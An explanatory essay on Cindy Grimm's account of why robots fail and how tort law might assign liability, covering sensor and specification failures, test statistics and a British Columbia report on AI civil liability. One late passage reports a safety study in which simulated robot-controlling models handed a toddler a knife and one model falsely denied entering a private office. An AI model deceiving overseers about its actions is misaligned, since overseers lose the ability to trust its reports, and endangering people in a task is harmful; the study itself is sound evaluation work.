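# Cindy Grimm on how autonomous systems fail and what that means for law and policy

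## Cindy Grimm's work and the legal terms it uses

Cindy Grimm is a professor at Oregon State University, where she directs the robotics programme. She mostly researches robot hands and farm robots, and she also writes with legal scholars about robots that hurt people. In her legal work, she starts by asking how the people who build a robot can be at fault for behaviour they could not predict.

Under American tort law, which lets an injured person sue for compensation, a defendant is normally at fault for failing to guard against a harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021) explain in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* why this standard fits autonomous systems badly. These systems are machines that sense their surroundings and pursue an assigned goal without continuous human control. Their software is deterministic, so the same inputs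 always produce the same outputs. But several programs often run at once, and their inputs come from sensors in a world that hardly ever repeats itself exactly, so nobody can list in advance everything the machine will do.

In March 2018 a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024) records that the company's test cars had safely completed that route 50,000 times before, and that the human test driver was looking at a phone. Northeastern University's *Who is at fault when systems powered by AI put humans in danger?*, an article about the work of Grimm's co-author Woodrow Hartzog, suggests that the blame could lie with the engineers whose system failed to identify the pedestrian, the people who left out automatic emergency braking, or the distracted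 driver. Grimm and her co-authors argue that a court could look for fault in how thoroughly builders test a robot and what they tell other people about its limits, because builders control those things even though they cannot fully control what the robot does.

### Career and texts

Grimm came to robots from computer graphics. Her research website lists a PhD from Brown University in 1995 on surface modelling (describing curved shapes to a computer), two years at Microsoft Research on facial animation and ten years on the computer science faculty at Washington University in St. Louis. Her earlier projects included models of the developing heart and a study of how the shape of a bat's ears affects its sonar. The publication list on her website's *Sitemap* page shows that she was working with the roboticist William Smart by 2003, when they described Lewis, a robot that wandered around weddings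 and receptions taking pictures of the guests. Smart is now also at Oregon State and is her co-author on most of the legal work, along with Hartzog, a professor of law.

Grimm's work on farm robots has shaped what she says about policy. *Is the juice worth the squeeze?* (Grossman, 2021) reports on a workshop about regulating delivery robots, where Grimm described her apple-picking machines, which succeed only if someone has pruned the trees to make picking simpler. She calls this making a "tunnel" for the robot, meaning that people narrow the task so the machine doesn't have to be "smarter". She also said that robots are "just a box of 1s and 0s" and complained that people at the conference tended to treat a robot as a thing and write rules around it. She would rather start with the task, then ask what the machine can and can't do and what happens when someone uses it for something else.

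Her main texts and talks on law and policy, in order:

- In 2017 Smart, Grimm and Hartzog brought a paper on fault to We Robot, a conference for lawyers and engineers that first met in 2012; Grimm's publication list gives its title as "A framework for implementing meaningful human control of autonomous systems".
- Also in 2017, Margot Kaminski, Matthew Rueben, Smart and Grimm published "Averting Robot Eyes", on robots and privacy, in the *Maryland Law Review*.
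- In February 2018 Grimm, Hartzog and Smart (2018), in *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems*, proposed a way for builders to document their efforts to make a system safe.
- In 2021 Smart and colleagues set out the education theory of fault in the *Notre Dame Journal on Emerging Technologies*, with four kinds of failure that they call syntactic, semantic, testing and warning.
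- In September 2021 Grimm and Thomasen (2021), in *On the Practicalities of Robots in Public Spaces*, offered a method for matching the rules for sidewalk delivery robots to what the technology can do.
- From November 2021 Grimm and Kristen Thomasen, a legal scholar at the University of British Columbia, sat on the committee that wrote the British Columbia Law Institute's report on AI and tort law, which came out in April 2024.
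- In November 2023 Grimm spoke to the Oregon State Bar association, and her entry for the talk, *AI and Civil Liability*, names the Institute's report as part of its basis.
- In December 2023 she gave a seminar on the same subject to roboticists at Oregon State.

Only the 2023 talks are Grimm's alone. She developed the theory of fault with two other people, and a committee of Grimm, practising lawyers, legal scholars, a cardiologist and others produced the Institute's report.

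Her latest policy-related papers on the list date from 2024 and concern the public's experience of delivery robots. For one of them, *How Do Starship Robots Affect Everyday Campus Life?*, Schneider, Robinson and colleagues (2024) interviewed people at a university where the robots already operate. Grimm and Smart were also regulars at We Robot, where they demonstrated the limits of robot hardware to lawyers. By 2025 Jason Millar and AJung Moon had taken over the demonstration. Grossman (2025) describes in *Catoptromancy* how they ran it that year with six people playing the parts of a robot.

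### Her short answer on civil liability

The December 2023 seminar comes closest to summarizing Grimm's own position. In *Robotics Seminar 12/8*, Smart invited colleagues to hear about Grimm's work helping to draft guidance "for the Canadian government". This is slightly inaccurate, because the Institute is an independent law reform body in British Columbia, although the province's Ministry of Attorney General helps to fund it and sent an observer to the committee.

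In her abstract in *AI, Robots, and Civil Liability*, an Oregon State University seminar notice, Grimm asks how civil liability should "think" about AI. Her short answer is that AI is "just another part of product development, with a few caveats." One caveat is that AI and robotics add risks that conventional engineering does not have. Another is an engineering trade-off in which AI lets a machine handle a wider range of changing conditions, but this also makes it hard to verify that the machine will work as expected.

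The 2018 paper helps explain why. Engineers can set standards for steel reinforcing bars because steel behaves predictably between the values they test. Grimm and colleagues point out that if an autonomous system is tested on inputs *a* and *c*, there is usually no guarantee that its response to an input *b* between them will fall between the two tested responses. Passing both tests therefore gives much less assurance about *b* than it would for steel.

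Grimm also cautions that AI "makes discoverability very challenging for the plaintiff". Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side obtains evidence from the other. An injured person who cannot find out why the machine did what it did will struggle to prove that anyone was careless.

All this comes from a single paragraph advertising a talk, so it should not carry too much weight. The paragraph places Grimm among those who would work from existing product law, but it does not show which liability rule she would choose.

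### From sensing to acting

A robot runs in a loop in which it senses, estimates what the readings mean, decides what to do, and acts. In an example adapted from the 2021 article, someone wants a small wheeled robot to fetch a red ball.

The robot first senses its surroundings. Its camera measures how much light arrives in three ranges of wavelength, corresponding to red, green and blue, and turns each measurement into a number. A second sensor measures distance by sending out a laser pulse and timing its return. At a 2018 workshop that Grossman (2018) describes in *Late, noisy, and wrong*, Smart explained that the timer counts the oscillations of a crystal, so the sensor cannot measure any time shorter than one oscillation.

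Next the software estimates what is out there. A programmer has already set which combinations of the three numbers count as "red". If enough neighbouring pixels fall inside that set, and the patch has about the right size and shape, the program records a red ball and its distance. The program treats a colour just outside the set as not red, the same as it treats blue.

The decision can be as simple as driving forward if a ball is ahead and out of reach. The motors then turn the wheels, the robot moves slightly, and the camera takes new measurements.

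The robot measures light and infers that there is a red ball from physics and assumptions, one of which is that the lamp is white. Smart and colleagues note that a white ball under a red lamp may look the same to the robot as a red ball under a white one. They add that designers often leave such assumptions unstated, which matters a good deal for a theory of fault that depends on who told whom about the limits of a machine.

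The distance reading depends on assumptions too. Smart and Grimm once tried to detect people's legs for an art installation in Portland, but the detector failed on visitors in black jeans, presumably because dark denim reflects too little light. Bad timing can also make the loop fail. Moon told the 2025 workshop about a student's robot that kept missing a croissant by 30 centimetres. Its sensor was slow, so the robot acted on out-of-date readings and moved half a second too early. Adding a pause fixed the problem.

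### One accident under three rules

In February 2015 a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked up the hair of a woman who was asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. Smart and colleagues use the accident to show how even a simple robot can surprise people. The robot presumably did not register the hair as an obstacle, the woman may have assumed that it would avoid her, and the designers may never have thought about people who sleep on floor mats. The article does not say who should have paid, but imagining the woman suing the manufacturer in an American court helps show how the main liability rules differ.

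To prove negligence, she has to show that reasonable care against a foreseeable risk would have prevented the injury. A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person would have recognised it beforehand. The court then compares the risk with the burden of avoiding it, and Grimm and colleagues write that a defendant who skips a precaution that costs less than the risk is negligent. The manufacturer would say that nobody pictured a head at floor level. That is a poor excuse for a company selling in South Korea, though it might work for one selling only in Europe or the Americas, where sleeping on a floor mat is less common. The precautions also look cheap, since the company could have tested the machine with a wig on a mat or added a line to the manual. So the woman has a decent case, but she may need the company's test records to prove it, and Grimm worries about access to such evidence. Some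 courts would also ask whether she was careless to sleep while the machine was running, and would divide the loss accordingly.

Strict liability removes most of that argument. The manufacturer pays if its vacuum cleaner caused the injury, however careful the company was, and extensive test results are no defence. Deciding whom the rule covers is harder. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* describes a school of thought that would hold an AI system's developers, or anyone using it for their own purposes, strictly liable. If the rule covered users and the sleeper had been a guest, the guest might be able to sue the householder who switched the machine on.

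Product liability is the law on harm from defective products, and it borrows from both of the other rules. Everything depends on what is supposed to be wrong with the vacuum cleaner:

- If this particular unit left the factory with a missing guard, the manufacturer is liable even if it took all reasonable care.
- If every unit has the same fault, for instance a brush that keeps turning once hair has wound round it, the woman would have to argue that the design is defective. The result is hard to call, since the test for a defective design is, according to Smart and colleagues, among the most contested in tort law.
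- If the manual contains no warning about people lying on the floor, she could argue that the product is defective for that reason. American law accepts such a claim when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk.

The claim about the manual raises foreseeability again, so moving from negligence to product liability does not remove the question Grimm and her co-authors started with. Arguments about robots will often concern design or warnings, because a robot may do exactly what its makers built it to do and still hurt someone.

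### Developer, procurer and end-user

The "manufacturer" discussed so far may in practice be more than one company, because the people who know how a sensor fails may not work for the firm that sells the finished robot. Grimm and colleagues divide those involved into three roles.

Developers build the sensors and algorithms and want them to work better and in more settings, but are largely indifferent to how they are used. Procurers, whom the paper also calls merchants, assemble the components into a product for a particular use. They have to understand the customer's needs and the available technology well enough to connect the two, but they don't have to be experts in either. End-users use the product to get something done. They know their own work or home, and nobody expects them to understand the technology, although some products may require training.

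One company can fill more than one of these roles. A vacuum cleaner company that designs its own obstacle sensor is both developer and procurer. If it buys the sensor from another company, the knowledge needed to prevent the accident may be split between the two. The sensor's developer may know that it misses thin strands lying flat on a carpet, but not that it will be used in a vacuum cleaner. The vacuum cleaner company may know that some of its customers sleep on the floor, but may never have asked whether the sensor detects hair. The woman on the mat knows nothing about the sensor or how it was tested. In the 2018 framework, end-users do not deal with developers directly, so she will learn what the developer knows about the sensor only if the procurer passes it on.

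## Why robots fail, in Grimm's account

Grimm and her co-authors describe two technical ways a robot can fail. In a syntactic failure, the robot misidentifies an object or a property of the world from its sensor readings. In a semantic failure, the software does not correctly express what people meant the robot to do. The other two kinds, testing and warning failures, concern what people neglected to check or pass on, and matter mostly for deciding who should pay.

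### Sensors and the meaning of "red"

Under a red lamp, a robot's camera registers a white ball as red. Even in good light, what the robot identifies as red depends a lot on which numbers the programmer counts as red.

Smart and colleagues give some figures that help here. They imagine a cluster of 216 pixels with red values from 234 to 245, green values from 32 to 234 and blue values from 126 to 201, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Then they ask whether the cluster is an apple, a shirt or something entirely new. They don't offer these ranges as a definition of red, but suppose a programmer used them as one:

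- A pixel of (234, 100, 150), a strong pink, counts as red. A pixel of (233, 100, 150) does not, although nobody could tell the two apart by eye.
- A pixel of (240, 100, 150) also counts. If the lamp dims by 3% and the values fall in proportion, the pixel becomes about (233, 97, 146) and stops being red.
- A pixel of (240, 230, 130) is pale yellow, and it counts as red.

Grimm's Brookings article, *The danger of anthropomorphic language in robotic AI systems*, gives (232, 3, 3) as an example of the exact value that a specification for "red" might contain. Most people would readily call that colour red, yet it falls outside all three ranges. Nobody meant the two texts to match, but the mismatch illustrates what can happen when a customer and a programmer have different ideas of red and never compare numbers.

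Every reading also contains a small measurement error, so an object near the edge of the range can switch between "red" and "not red" from one image to the next even though nothing in the room has changed. The programmer can widen the range to stop this, but then it will include more things that aren't red.

Checking shape as well as colour does not always help. Grimm's example is a robot that treats any red pixels forming a rough circle as an apple. When someone walks past in a shirt with a hot air balloon on it, the robot tries to drive its gripper through the person to pick up the balloon. Grimm points out that anyone who has read how the detector works would expect this. Face detectors have the same weakness. Smart and colleagues imagine a museum robot with orders to photograph anyone it meets at night, which might spend its time photographing portraits of "long-dead Dutch merchants and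 their wives".

### Behaviour between tested cases

A developer can test a detector on thousands of apples and shirts, but the robot will still encounter some that nobody tested. How much this matters depends on how the software behaves between the tested cases.

For simple machines, engineers can use control theory to guarantee that a small change in a sensor reading produces a predictable change in behaviour, within a stated range. Smart and colleagues use a household thermostat as their example. The more someone turns it up, the more the heating comes on. If a deep neural network (a model that learns its response from examples) ran the thermostat, they write, nobody could predict the effect of a small change without having seen that exact change before. In a footnote, they attribute this to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. The thermostat needs three, while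 a modern network has millions.

Having fewer parameters does not always make a system more predictable. The rule "replace *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*)" contains a single fixed number, but repeating it can turn a small change in the starting value into a large change in the result. Ten rounds give about 0.04 starting from 0.300 and about 0.62 starting from 0.301. A model that multiplies each of a million inputs by a fixed weight and adds up the results has a million parameters, yet anyone with the weights can calculate exactly how far a given change in the inputs will move the answer.

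Two other things seem to matter more: how steeply the output can change as the input changes, and how many different inputs there are. If a thermostat's only input is a dial with forty settings, engineers can run even an enormous network on all forty and record each output. They can't test every possible camera image, because even a colour image of ten pixels by ten has 256³⁰⁰ possible versions.

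Recent tests on robots give the parameter claim only weak support. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared six models that turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a simulated robot arm. All six completed between 96% and 99% of the standard tasks. The researchers then changed the camera position, robot, lighting, background, image noise and object layout, and separately changed the wording of the instructions.

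| Model | Parameters (billions) | Success in changed surroundings | Success with reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 2.0 | 80.5% | 70.5% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 3.4 | 75.1% | 74.3% |
| π0.5 | 3.6 | 85.3% | 71.3% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.7 | 73.9% | 75.7% |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 8.9 | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| FastWAM | 12.4 | 70.7% | 51.2% |

The largest model did worst on both tests, but the second largest did best with reworded instructions. GR00T-N1.7 and π0.5 are almost the same size but scored ten points apart in changed surroundings. The rank correlation between size and success is −0.6 for changed surroundings and close to zero for reworded instructions, but six models that differ in design and training data are weak evidence. Success is also not quite the same as predictability, since a robot that fails every time someone moves its camera is predictable.

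The model's sensor input can make a much bigger difference. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one model with and without an extra camera on the robot's wrist. On the standard tasks, the version with the wrist camera scored 97% and the version without it scored 95%. When the researchers moved the main camera, those success rates fell to 60% and 17%.

### Objects that each sensor misses

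Adding sensors helps, but each new sensor has gaps, as Smart and colleagues show with a series of examples. A bump sensor stops a robot only after it touches something, which is fine for a vacuum cleaner but much less so for a 300-pound machine moving at speed. A laser can detect obstacles from a distance, giving the robot time to slow down, but lasers have trouble detecting glass and thin objects such as table legs. A camera might detect the table legs but miss a person in plaid trousers. The 2016 Tesla crash, in which the car's sensor system misidentified a truck as a cloud, is another example.

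The South Korean vacuum cleaner accident shows how a sensor problem can combine with a design oversight. The sensors presumably missed the woman's hair, and the designers may not have considered people who sleep on floor mats. Fixing either problem might have prevented the accident. A designer who had thought of the mats would have had a reason to test the sensors on hair.

A robot can draw the wrong conclusion even when its sensor is right. Smart and colleagues describe a self-driving wheelchair that detects no kerb at one point in a street, mistakes the empty road for an empty sidewalk, and chooses it because the real sidewalk is crowded. A person would not make this mistake, because people know a great deal about streets besides their kerbs. The article argues that giving a robot all such background knowledge is "simply impossible" because there is too much of it, it is inconsistent (an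 apple-shaped balloon both is and isn't an apple), and people struggle to put it into words.

### The security robot that keeps asking for a pass

Even if the sensors work and the robot identifies everything correctly, it can do the wrong thing, because someone had to turn an instruction into software. Grimm and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that patrols a factory at night and raises an alarm if it finds anyone without a security pass.

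They begin with a table that pairs each noun and verb with what the robot will use. A "person" becomes a person-shaped blob on an infrared camera. "Equipment" becomes a non-wall obstacle that a laser detects at knee height. A "security pass" becomes a radio tag that the robot can read within ten feet. To "confront" someone is to move within three feet and ask for the pass, and to "patrol" is to visit every place the robot can reach, covering a set number of square metres an hour with little backtracking.

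A second table combines these words into rules, which amount to the following:

1. Always patrol, and always check for people and for changes in the equipment.
2. After detecting a person, confront them.
3. After confronting them, verify the pass.
4. If that fails, raise the alarm.

The rules fail when the human guard walks in, although each looks sensible on its own. The robot detects a person, approaches, asks for the pass and reads a valid tag, so it raises no alarm. But the camera still registers a person, so the second rule applies again. The robot keeps confronting the guard for as long as the guard stays in view, because none of the rules refers to past events. Grimm and colleagues say that the procurer would have to add another verb, "track", so that the robot can keep track of whom it has already checked.

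"Track" then needs its own entry in the first table, which will be hard to write. If the guard walks behind some shelving and a person-shaped blob comes out on the other side, the software needs a way to decide whether it is the same person. The paper also notes that two people at once would require further rules. Judging from the distances in the table, one reason may be that the robot can read a tag from ten feet away, so an intruder standing next to the guard might pass the check on the guard's tag.

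A human guard hears "patrol the building" and fills all this in without noticing. In the 2021 article's other examples, the guard also knows not to leave the building to question someone seen through a window, and to stop at a polite distance, which may differ between the United States and Japan. According to the article, some semantic failures are inevitable however careful everyone is. That seems right for rules written by hand, since the missing verb only becomes obvious once someone works through the example.

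### Cleaning robots at an airport

Something similar happens with robots already in commercial use. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two floor-cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, during ordinary daytime work at a large European airport. From six hours of video they picked out 40 incidents and transcribed 22 shorter clips moment by moment. They chose incidents that had gone wrong or unusually well, or that seemed typical or odd, so the clips are good evidence of how trouble develops but can't show how often it happens.

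The robots mostly avoided collisions, but they got in the way:

- One stopped directly in the path of a couple and of a mother with a child. After a few seconds the pedestrians started to walk round it, at which point it set off again, and the mother had to pull her child along to get past.
- At a café, a robot headed for the gap between the first and second people in a queue. They moved apart to let it through. It stopped, wiggled, and eventually went round the queue instead.
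- Outside some toilets, a robot cleaned back and forth about a metre from the doors, drove between a couple and their luggage, and finally came to a halt in front of the entrance.
- At a gate that had been quiet when the cleaning started, passengers came off a plane and the robot got stuck among them until a supervisor drove it away.

Brown and colleagues do not use Grimm's categories, but most of these look like semantic failures. The robots detected people and bags well enough not to hit them, but they lacked a human cleaner's understanding of "clean the floor", which includes coming back once the plane has emptied and not mopping through a queue. The researchers caution that the robots may not be particularly advanced, and that they studied only two machines at one airport over a short period. I would add that a sudden stop could have several causes, and video from outside the machine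 can't always show whether the task was badly specified or a sensor registered something that wasn't there.

### Control and usefulness

The airport's cleaners preferred to send the robots out at night, when the gates are less busy. This works, but it makes the robots less useful during the day. Smart and colleagues see a general trade-off here, in which "control comes at the expense of generalizability". The more tightly roboticists control a robot's behaviour in one setting, the less useful it is in others.

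The factory robot shows what the control side involves. Its knee-height laser misses tall, thin objects and fails in bright daylight. The procurer can require that all thin objects go in containers, tables have drapes and no area is in full sunlight. The robot becomes more reliable, but only in a factory that follows these rules. Alternatively, the developer can add a vertical laser, which costs more and will have its own gaps.

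The other side of the trade-off is to let the robot generalise from examples, which gives the developer less control. If a detector keeps labelling red apples as people in red shirts, the developer shows it more apples marked "not human" until it improves. Smart and colleagues compare this to coaching. The improvement applies only to inputs that are "like" the training images, and they admit that "like" has a very complicated definition. They also see benefits in giving up some control, because emergence, meaning behaviour that the makers of a complex system did not plan or predict, can include solutions that no person would have found.

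Safety engineers face the same trade-off. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the roboticist Alexander Robey explains that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough to keep older robots safe, because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. A robot that takes open-ended instructions is harder to limit in this way. Robey's co-author George Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but harmful onto someone's hand. A limit on the arm's movement would not prevent the second while allowing the first.

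Still, the trade-off describes a developer's choices at a given time, and better methods can shift it. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that humanoid robots from the company Figure completed 56% of trials of household tasks, such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 homes that were new to them. A version without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. The improvement did not require making the homes more uniform. But a robot that succeeds just over half the time is still far from one whose behaviour a developer could vouch for.

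### Robots run by large learned models

The claim about background knowledge has aged worst. Smart and colleagues gave three reasons why nobody could encode it, but all three are reasons why nobody could write it down. Models that learn from huge collections of text and images don't need anyone to do that. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's general-purpose model Astra to a humanoid robot in a kitchen that the system had never encountered, with no training specific to that kitchen. The robot threw away the milk and orange juice cartons that had gone bad when asked to, and it fetched medicine that was out of view in response to "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" A programmer working from a table of nouns and verbs would have found either request very hard to specify.

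But knowledge doesn't help a robot that misreads what is in front of it. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then as scenes in which the model controlled a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but when they controlled the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings. The smaller model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to bring out failures, so these are not real-world rates. Still, Grimm's account would lead us to expect the gap between the two versions, since a robot can apply a rule about toddlers and knives only if it recognizes the toddler and the knife.

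In 62 of 100 runs in the same experiments, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office despite knowing or suspecting that it had. Such false denials have no obvious place among Grimm's four kinds of failure, which cover what a robot misidentifies and what people fail to specify, test or pass on.

The sensing failures have changed. Grimm and her co-authors mostly worry about colour and light, but the models that Wang and colleagues tested succeeded 95% of the time on average when the lighting changed and 58% when the camera was moved. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also reports that, across earlier studies, camera angle and starting positions usually matter more than lighting or background. Fei and colleagues found a reason for some of this. When they blacked out the main camera, three of the models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials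 using only the wrist camera, which gives a steady close-up view whatever the room looks like.

There is a decent case that this is a problem engineers are about to fix rather than a deep one. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) traces most of the loss in performance to how the models represent space, and argues that existing models have untapped robustness. (VLA stands for vision-language-action, and VLA models turn images and instructions into movements.) Progress has also been quick. In 2025 Fei and colleagues found that the model π0 succeeded 16% of the time with a moved camera, and in 2026 Wang and colleagues got 71% from its successor, π0.5, although different teams ran the two tests.

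Tests on physical robots suggest that some of the old gaps will last longer. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a training method for coping with new camera positions. The method worked in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid. On a task with a headphone stand, it raised successes from 5 to 14 out of 30, and the remaining problems included thin objects and uncertainty about depth. The laser in the 2021 article also failed on thin objects.

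Semantic failure has changed more. Fei and colleagues changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, which was in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry on with the original task. On some tasks, one model did about as well with no instruction at all. In the factory example, a person had left out a verb, and another person could find the gap by reading the table. Here the instruction was clear, and there was no table to read because training had linked a scene to a movement with little regard for the words. Newer models do better, but when Wang and colleagues reworded instructions without changing their meaning, average success still fell from about 97% to 71%.

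This complicates Grimm's remedy as well as her diagnosis. In her Brookings commentary, she argues that every complex system consists of smaller components that people can characterise and test. That is true of a robot with a separate apple detector, but much less clearly true of a single model that goes straight from pixels to movements, where a developer would have nothing precise to write next to "apple". HomeBody is closer to what Grimm has in mind, since its general model calls on separate skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers, which engineers can test individually. They would still have to test how the model chooses between those skills.

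## Who should pay when a robot causes harm

When a robot hurts someone, the cost can fall on the companies that built it, the person using it or the victim. Grimm and her co-authors would divide the cost according to what each party tested and what it told the others.

### Fault for what builders test and disclose

Smart and colleagues don't blame builders for failing to predict everything a robot will do. They separate "known unknowns", which builders know they haven't checked, from things nobody has thought of, and treat only the latter as truly unforeseeable. A developer that has never tested its person detector in moonlight can easily know that it skipped that test, even though it can't predict how the detector will behave.

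A testing failure occurs when someone omits a necessary test or carries it out badly. In the article's example, a developer records all the test data for a security robot on moonless Friday nights with few people about. On a Monday with a full moon, the light changes the colours in the camera image, which may cause the person detector to fail. Even if the developer adds test data with groups of people on dark nights, the robot may still fail on a group in moonlight. Nobody can test every combination, so the authors expect builders to weigh the cost of each test against the likelihood of the condition, much as a court weighs precautions in a negligence case.

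They also suggest a way to collect realistic tests. The robot follows a human guard for a few nights, and the guard presses a button whenever someone looks suspicious. The developer then checks whether the software picks out the same people.

A warning failure occurs when nobody tells a procurer or end-user about a problem they could have avoided. Some cars use a distance sensor to slow down automatically for the vehicle in front, but the sensor can miss a vehicle with glass on the back or a long, thin load sticking out. Drivers who don't know how the sensor works may believe the car "knows" when to slow down, and are unlikely to notice when it doesn't.

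The article sets out four duties to explain things, three of them between developer and procurer:

| Who explains | To whom | What | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Procurer | How the sensors can misidentify things | The "red shirt" detector finds red, person-shaped blobs and fails under blue light |
| Procurer | Developer | The task and conditions, in terms the sensors can measure | The robot will work in moonlight and should ignore people outside the window |
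| Developer | Procurer | How the software carries out the request, and how that can fail | The robot uses a map to tell who is outside, and may be wrong about its own position |
| Procurer | End-user | Where the product is safe to use, and which dangers the user can avoid | The car is not safe to use off-road |

These duties give a court specific things to check. If the developer told the procurer about the blue light and the procurer ignored it, the procurer is the obvious party to blame. If the procurer told the end-user not to take the robot outdoors and the end-user took it outdoors anyway, the end-user bears much of the fault, as long as the warning was good enough for them to avoid the harm.

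Grimm and colleagues also propose that companies share their test sets and add new cases as they discover failures. They compare this to the safety standards for cribs and car seats, which change often, usually because a new kind of case has come up. A robot would not have to be perfect to pass. In their example, the buyer of a security robot might require it to detect 80% of intruders. Stating the number is useful because a court can then ask whether it was reasonable to accept that the robot would miss one intruder in five. But companies may be reluctant to publish failures that could help people sue them, and a developer could tune its system to the published tests without improving it elsewhere.

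The authors call the theory "a provocation". They do not argue that it is preferable in all contexts, and in some they find the case for strict liability "compelling". They also leave open which tests matter most and how a developer can show that recorded or simulated data resembles the places where the robot will work. Without good answers, they write, they are only postponing the problem.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

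Suppose a developer puts a sidewalk robot through 3,000 independent encounters with pedestrians and it never fails. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, but the tests don't support a much stronger claim. At a rate of 0.1%, a robot that meets 500 people a day would fail once every two days on average.

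Not every failure injures someone, but even one serious failure a year may be too many. The robot meets 182,500 people a year, so ruling out a rate above one failure a year, with the same confidence, would take about 550,000 tests without a failure.

All this holds only if the tests resemble conditions on the street. If one in 50 real encounters is of a kind the tests didn't include, and the robot fails in half of those, its failure rate is at least 1%. That is ten times the supposed limit, or five failures a day.

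The Tempe crash shows both problems. Even if the 50,000 safe runs before it were independent, they would rule out only a crash rate above about one in 17,000. The British Columbia Law Institute reports that the software could recognise a pedestrian or a bicycle but not the two together. Most of those runs presumably didn't include someone walking a bicycle across the road, so they provided very little evidence of how the car would respond to one.

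Under a fault rule, liability depends on whether the developer took care, and a long test record is still good evidence that it did. But someone has to decide how many tests are enough, and the education theory does not give a number.

### The bystander who never got a warning

Warnings about a robot's limits pass from developer to procurer to end-user, but they don't reach pedestrians. For example, a delivery company can explain those limits to the restaurant that uses its robot, but not to everyone on the sidewalk.

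Smart and colleagues reply that if an adequate warning isn't possible, the procurer must make the product safe whatever the user does, or go "back to the drawing board". If neither warnings nor safeguards will work, it may be better not to deploy the robot. They are mostly thinking of drivers, who are bad at suddenly taking over from an automated car, but the reasoning applies at least as well to people who never received a warning.

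This works when a safer design was available. It is less satisfying when everyone tested and warned as carefully as could be expected and the robot still ran into a pedestrian. A court can then find no fault, which leaves the pedestrian to bear the loss, or call the deployment a fault simply because someone got hurt, which amounts to strict liability.

### The case for strict liability

David Vladeck, an American law professor, thinks the victim should not bear that loss. In a 2014 article on driverless cars, he argued for strict liability in cases where nobody can establish fault. Smart and colleagues quote his four reasons:

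1. The victims did nothing wrong, and compensating them is valuable in its own right.
2. The makers can absorb the cost or spread it through their prices. If one car in 10,000 causes a $500,000 injury, for instance, an extra $50 on each car covers it.
3. Everyone avoids the "enormous transaction costs" of arguing in court about fault that nobody can establish.
4. A predictable rule may encourage innovation more than an unpredictable search for someone to blame.

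The third reason is a particular problem for the education theory. Three companies could spend years and a lot of money arguing over who told whom about a sensor while the victim waits. Under strict liability, the manufacturer might still sue its sensor supplier, but the victim would not have to wait for the outcome.

Ryan Calo, another American law professor, predicted in 2015 that emergent systems would sometimes "legitimately surprise all involved", particularly when they interact with each other, and that courts might need something other than foreseeability to assess liability. The education theory partly addresses this, because a court can ask whether the developer should have known that it had not tested a condition, even if nobody could have predicted the accident. But some surprises would get past any reasonable set of tests, and courts might still need another way to assess liability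 for those.

### Why British Columbia's committee kept fault

The committee behind the British Columbia Law Institute's 2024 report considered both men's work and recommended keeping fault as the basis for liability, although most responses to its consultation had leaned towards strict liability for at least the high-risk systems. The whole committee made the recommendations, not Grimm alone.

The committee argued that a company has less reason to raise its standards if it must pay no matter how careful it is. One respondent objected that the company would still save money by preventing accidents, and the committee conceded that this might be true "to an extent". The objection seems stronger than that, because a company that pays for every injury gains from any precaution that costs less than the injuries it prevents. Under a fault rule, a company gains little by doing more than a court would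 require.

The committee's argument about insurance is better. If insurers refuse to cover risks that companies can't eliminate, smaller companies may leave the field, and a victim may win a judgment that nobody can pay. According to the report, American product law moved away from strict liability after an insurance crisis in the late 20th century. The committee also doubted that anyone could yet define "high-risk" clearly enough to justify a separate rule for such systems.

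Keeping fault means that victims have to prove it, which may be very hard. When teachers in Houston sued over dismissals based on a scoring algorithm, the software supplier withheld the algorithm from the teachers and from the school district they were suing. It eventually gave the teachers' expert very limited access. To help people in this position, the committee would let a court infer that a lack of reasonable care caused the harm if three conditions hold:

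- The victim proves that the AI system's output caused the harm.
- The evidence as a whole neither shows that the defendants took reasonable care nor explains the system's behaviour in a way consistent with such care.
- Because of the system's characteristics, such as its opacity, nobody could reasonably expect the victim to identify the particular act or omission responsible.

The judge would apply this test after hearing all the evidence. A defendant could rebut the inference by showing that it took reasonable care in its own role, even if the other defendants did not. If the South Korean vacuum cleaner case came before such a court, and the court counted the vacuum cleaner as an AI system, the manufacturer could offer records of tests with hair on the floor as evidence of care. Without such records or other evidence of care, it might well lose, even if the woman never found out what went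 wrong in the software. This partly addresses Grimm's worry about discoverability and gives companies a reason to keep the kind of records that she and her co-authors recommend.

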